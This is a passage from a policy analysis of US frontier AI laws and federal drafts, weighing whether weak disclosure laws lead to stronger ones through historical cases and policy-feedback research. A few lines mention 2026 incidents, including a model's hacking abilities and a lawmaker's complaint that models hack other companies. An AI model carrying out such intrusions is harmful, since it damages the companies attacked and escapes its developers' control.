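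SB 53 uses these numbers to determine which risks a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use the same numbers to determine when the government may intervene. A company could now cite SB 53's threshold as the accepted definition of a danger serious enough to justify stopping a release. The critics' warning about a weak precedent is more convincing here than in Illinois, where legislators copied the definitions and then added a stronger duty.

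The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He argued that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than under existing law, partly because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

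The ban New York dropped covered any unreasonable risk of critical harm, while Anthropic's draft requires the danger to be imminent, which is difficult to prove about a model that nobody has used yet. The need for a court order does not by itself make the draft weaker than the ban.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER bill but credited it with better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

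### Did companies resist more once they had disclosure laws?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most active companies, supported Illinois's audit bill in May 2026, before Hugging Face disclosed the hack. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that also included third-party audits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). On audits, this counts against the view that the enacted laws gave away leverage, because companies should then have resisted further duties more strongly once they had the settlement they wanted.

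That support had limits. The institute pointed out that the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations relied on methods that did not yet exist. Anthropic's draft would have evaluators assess both the company and its models, whereas Illinois's law only checks whether a developer follows its own framework. But Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also displace Illinois's law, so Anthropic was proposing to replace an audit duty it had supported with one that was broader but less strict about who could do the audits.

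The companies conceded less on the other provisions. OpenAI supported a bill containing a liability shield, after the industry had complained mainly about liability for years. Anthropic proposed strict limits on the government's power to block a model. The disclosure laws did not make either company visibly more willing to accept liability or outside control over releases. This doesn't prove that the laws made them more resistant, because OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic had never formally supported it.

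The trade groups are a simpler case because they opposed the bills in all three states. The earlier concessions had not ended their opposition, so legislators had no bargain with them to lose by asking for more.

The leverage argument also leaves out the bargaining power that legislators gained. Companies want preemption partly because it would displace existing state laws, and each stronger state law gives them more reason to accept federal duties in exchange. Congress had less to offer them before states passed frontier laws. SB 53 added to this leverage, and Illinois's audit law added more. Congress would give it up only if it agreed to preemption in return for duties no stronger than those the states already had.

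### How much did the 2026 incidents change?

Audits differ from the other provisions in their timing. Illinois legislators passed their audit duty in May, and Obernolte and Trahan had released their first draft by early June, weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The break-in therefore cannot explain why audits returned in Illinois, although news of Claude Mythos Preview may have contributed.

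Most of the proposals on liability, shutdown and release control came after the incidents, which their sponsors often cited as a reason. Lieu and Moran acted within days. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings when he and his colleagues announced the SAFE AI Act, and Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. They did not cite any framework or incident report filed under a state law.

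The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a partial exception, since it proposed mandatory federal testing in September 2025. Some members of Congress already wanted strong rules, but the incidents gave them more allies and a specific failure to cite, and probably account for much of the growth in proposals since July. Schiff (2026) also wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the largest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

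Some of that pressure came from inside the companies. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The request went well beyond disclosure, but it did not commit the companies to any action.

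Trahan's change of mind is the closest match to what supporters of disclosure expected. She had not previously agreed to Obernolte's terms, but LawAI reports that she said Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to back the June draft. However, Anthropic was already publishing safety information before SB 53 required it, so she might well have learned about those abilities without the law. The draft would also have preempted California's law.

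## What happened to other laws that began weak or strong?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can yet say whether legislators will strengthen it or leave it as it is. Both have happened with older laws. Congress replaced weak laws on civil rights and air pollution with much stronger ones after seven years, but left a weak law on chemicals in place for forty years. Two states have also weakened laws that began strong. In May 2026, New York cut back its 2019 climate law and Colorado cut back its 2024 AI law.

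| Weak first law | What it lacked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act of 1957 | Federal power to sue over segregated schools | Civil Rights Act after 7 years, Voting Rights Act after 8 |
| Clean Air Act of 1963 | National limits on pollution | Strong national law after 7 years |
| Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 | Required tests for chemicals already on sale | Overhaul after 40 years |
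| California's privacy law of 2018 | A dedicated regulator | Stronger law by ballot measure after 2 years |
| Virginia's privacy law of 2021 | A dedicated regulator and a right for individuals to sue | Similar laws in at least 17 states by the end of 2024 |

### Why did Congress strengthen two of them?

Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, got the Civil Rights Act of 1957 past Southern senators by giving up its strongest section, which would have let the attorney general sue to desegregate schools. He also accepted jury trials for many officials accused of defying court orders on voting rights, although all-white Southern juries were unlikely to convict them. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Johnson assured disappointed liberals that passing one bill would make the next one easier, the same argument that supporters of SB 53 make.

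Congress made only small improvements to civil rights law in 1960, but in 1964 it gave the attorney general the power to sue to desegregate schools. Historians mostly credit the civil rights movement and the public reaction to the violence against it. Police attacks on demonstrators in Birmingham in 1963 led President Kennedy to propose a strong bill, which Johnson pushed through after Kennedy's assassination. The beating of marchers in Selma in March 1965 helped bring about the Voting Rights Act in much the same way.

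The 1957 act still contributed to the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It created a commission that could subpoena witnesses and document how officials kept Black citizens from voting. It also let the Justice Department sue over voting rights, and those lawsuits showed that suing county by county did not work. When the Supreme Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966, it cited estimates that Black voter registration in Mississippi had risen only from 4.4% to 6.4% between 1954 and 1964.

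A weak law's failures are more likely to be discovered if the law gives someone the power to investigate. Under SB 53, California's emergency office receives reports that companies write about themselves. New York's new office is closer to the 1957 commission, because it can write rules and must recommend changes to the law.

The Clean Air Act of 1963 mainly paid for research and state programs. Congress added federal standards for car exhaust in 1965. In 1970 it required national air quality standards and ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%.

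In their 1985 article *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argue that the 1963 Clean Air Act did little to bring about the 1970 one, and that pressure from the states mattered more. In their account, carmakers came to accept federal rules in the 1960s because they feared conflicting and stricter state ones. Then President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who expected to run against each other in 1972, competed to offer the stronger law while public concern was high. State pressure also matters now that AI companies want Congress to preempt state laws.

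### How did a weak chemicals law last forty years?

The Toxic Substances Control Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals, but it allowed about 62,000 chemicals already on the market to stay there without testing. Before the agency could order tests, it often needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, which the tests were supposed to provide. If the agency found a danger, it had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work.

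The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder restrictions would fail. The EPA never completed another such ban under the original law. The problem was widely known for decades, so evidence that a law is failing does not always lead to a better one.

Congress acted in 2016, after the chemical industry changed its position. States had begun restricting chemicals, and manufacturers wanted more uniform rules and a regulator that customers trusted. The new law required the EPA to review existing chemicals and dropped the "least burdensome" test. In exchange, it limited states' power to restrict chemicals. Members of Congress who want strong federal AI rules may have to accept similar limits on state AI laws.

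SB 53 has a milder version of the same flaw, since its narrow definition of an incident keeps some evidence from officials. But the flaw came to light within eight months, and OpenAI soon called for amendments. Chemical companies took far longer to support an overhaul.

### Did other states copy the weak privacy law?

California's legislature passed its first broad privacy law in June 2018 to persuade Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, to withdraw a ballot initiative. In 2020 he put another measure on the ballot, and about 56% of voters approved it. The measure created a privacy agency, added new rights and barred legislators from weakening the law's protections by ordinary amendment.

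The agency has since added rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that they fill in what had been little more than a placeholder in the law. Californians therefore gained new protections without another vote in the legislature. Advocates of AI audits could also try a ballot measure in California, but New York has no such procedure.

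Virginia's privacy law of March 2021 left enforcement to the attorney general and gave companies 30 days to correct any violation. Most of the states that passed privacy laws over the next three years used a similar structure. Some added stronger protections, such as Connecticut's requirement that companies honor browser signals that opt a user out of tracking and Maryland's stricter limits on collecting personal data.

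None of these states gave people a general right to sue. Vermont's legislature passed a limited one in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. Frontier AI laws have followed a similar path so far. New York and Illinois each added something to California's text, but neither restored liability. In both fields, states that copied a weak law could still strengthen oversight, but their laws omitted the provision that companies feared most.

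### Why did Colorado repeal its AI duties before they began?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the kind of duty that California dropped.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only delayed the start to June 2026. A working group that included the governor's office then drafted a replacement.

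Once the parties had a text, the legislature passed it quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the replacement bill was introduced on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

The new law removed the duty of care and the requirements to run risk management programs, assess a system's impact and report to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had supported stronger protections. People still have a right to know when AI plays a significant part in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, they can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

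Some of the pressure came from outside the state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the original act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had also come to think it went too far. "It was pretty aggressive," he said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

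The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the two sides still disagree about its details. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months after the state publishes its final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

Colorado's act did not set a strong precedent for other states either. MultiState found that legislators elsewhere introduced 33 broadly similar bills in 2025, but these made little progress. SB 53, a weaker law on a different AI problem, spread to two large states within a year. This matters for the argument that weak laws set weak precedents, because other states may not copy a strong law.

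### How did New York weaken a binding climate law?

New York's 2019 climate law required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and by 85% by 2050. It also ordered the state's environmental agency to issue regulations by January 1, 2024. By the end of 2024, officials had prepared a program that would have capped emissions and made polluters pay for permits. Governor Hochul decided in January 2025 not to proceed with it.

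Environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a court ordered the state to issue the regulations by February 2026 or get the legislature to change the law (Columbia Law School, *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law*, 2026). The state appealed, which suspended the order, and Hochul put her changes into the budget negotiations. The legislature passed them two days before the appeal hearing.

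The regulations are now due at the end of 2028. They must aim for a 60% cut by 2040 instead of meeting the firm 2030 deadline, but only as far as is "feasible and cost-effective". The 2050 limit remains binding. The legislature also changed how the state counts emissions. Under a method close to the new one, New York's total for the same 2023 emissions is 46% lower than under the old method.

Democratic legislators resisted for almost two months before giving in, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap* (2026). Hochul argued that following the original law would raise household bills. Shelley Welton, a law professor, replied in Bloomberg Government's *New York Green Advocates Reckon With Climate Loss to Hochul* (2026) that nobody could know this before the state had designed the program. As in Colorado, a governor doubted the law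 and legislators weakened it before its main duties had taken effect, so they never found out what those duties would have cost or achieved.

Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food & Water Watch blamed his own movement, calling its electoral work "a little anemic". *New York climate law rollback sparks attacks on incumbents* (French, 2026) reported that some primary challengers did attack incumbents over the rollback, but by then the vote was over.

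### Who gains a reason to defend a law?

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a law changes later politics, including who has the reason and means to defend or extend it. Béland, Campbell and Weaver (2022), in *Policy Feedback*, trace much of the research to a 1993 article by Paul Pierson. He argued that laws give some groups money and influence and change how people see their own interests. People and companies also plan and invest around a law, which makes it more expensive to replace. Pierson called this a lock-in effect.

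Social Security is the standard American example, but it started weak. Congress created it in 1935, and workers began paying the tax in 1937, but monthly pensions were not due to start until 1942. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer) describes how it lost popularity to a rival program that paid benefits immediately. Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and raised benefits, then strengthened the program again in 1950. Retired people became its most powerful defenders.

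Feedback can also work against a law. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and charged wealthier enrollees for the new benefits. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the highest charge. Congress had passed the law by a large majority but repealed it about a year later. The large majorities that passed the three state frontier AI laws therefore offer limited protection against repeal.

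A weak law can also reduce demand for a strong one. Béland and colleagues note that groups that get part of what they want have less reason to organize for the rest, and that "half solutions" make a problem seem less urgent to politicians. Their argument is the best theoretical support for the critics' fear that disclosure laws will take the place of stronger ones.

Laws against catastrophic risk are especially hard to defend because their benefits are spread thinly. If an AI law prevents a disaster, nobody knows that it saved them. New York's climate law had a similar problem. The legislature weakened most of its main provisions but strengthened one that had identifiable beneficiaries, raising the minimum share of clean energy benefits for disadvantaged communities from 35% to 40%.

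### Would auditors, regulators or companies defend stronger AI laws?

Auditors are the most likely new defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that laws with widely spread benefits tend to last when they pay someone to provide a service, because the providers then protect their income. An audit duty would give accounting firms and AI safety groups a reason to lobby for it every year. California gave up that lobby when it dropped audits. However, auditors gain from more audits, not necessarily stricter ones, and might oppose tough rules on their own independence.

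This lobby would take time to form. SB 53's audits would not have begun until 2030, so opponents could have spent more than four years trying to repeal the duty before any auditor earned a fee from it. Colorado's duties lasted less than half that long. Critics are right that California gave up something valuable, but keeping the audit clause would not have guaranteed any audits. Illinois's duty could also be repealed before its first audits in 2028, though voluntary audits could give auditors paying clients sooner.

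Regulators can also come to defend the laws they administer. Social Security's administrators protected the program during the Second World War, when it still had few beneficiaries, and later lobbied Congress to expand it. New York's AI office has some of the same advantages, since frontier AI is its main job and developers fund it. California's emergency office handles AI reports alongside fires and earthquakes, so it has less reason to seek more power over AI companies. But an agency's support may not be enough. In the climate case, New York's officials had their regulations ready, and the governor they worked for stopped them.

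Companies that have already paid to write frameworks and set up reporting systems lose little if their competitors must do the same. This helps explain why OpenAI wanted other states to copy the existing laws. It also makes the disclosure duties harder to repeal than Colorado's, which no company ever had to follow. But companies that already comply have less reason to accept new duties, although OpenAI and Anthropic did accept audits in Illinois.

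An AI company that accepts audits in principle may stop supporting them after a critical one. Béland and colleagues cite research showing that utilities and fossil fuel companies fought American clean energy laws harder once they realized how much the laws could cost them.

In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) argue that analysts should ask whether a policy will last as well as whether it can pass. Holding out for a strong law is then worth less than the simple calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed the law would survive. Considering durability also favors designs that start quickly and give someone a stake in the result. By that standard, an audit duty limited to a few companies but starting in 2027 might have been worth more than a broader one starting in 2030.

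### How much can these cases show?

These laws are famous partly because of what happened to them, so they cannot show how often weak laws become strong. Research on policy feedback has the same weakness. Patashnik and Zelizer quote Andrea Campbell, a leading scholar in the field, as complaining that studies tend to choose cases in which feedback occurred.

The same paper cites a broader study, which found that a federal spending program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, roughly one program in ten would end within a decade. This may understate the risk to an AI law, because spending programs have recipients who will fight for them and the figure does not count laws that survive in a weaker form, as New York's climate law did.

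A law's effects are also hard to separate from those of other events. Béland and colleagues point out that the same powerful groups may shape both the first law and the second, so the first need not have caused the second. The civil rights movement was growing before the Civil Rights Act of 1957 and might have won the laws of 1964 and 1965 without it.

Crises make these histories even harder to interpret. The protests in Birmingham and Selma drove the civil rights laws, and a surge of public alarm about pollution preceded the Clean Air Act of 1970. The chemicals law changed without a comparable shock, but only after four decades. If strengthening a law usually takes a crisis, the AI disclosure laws matter mainly for what they give legislators to work with when one comes.
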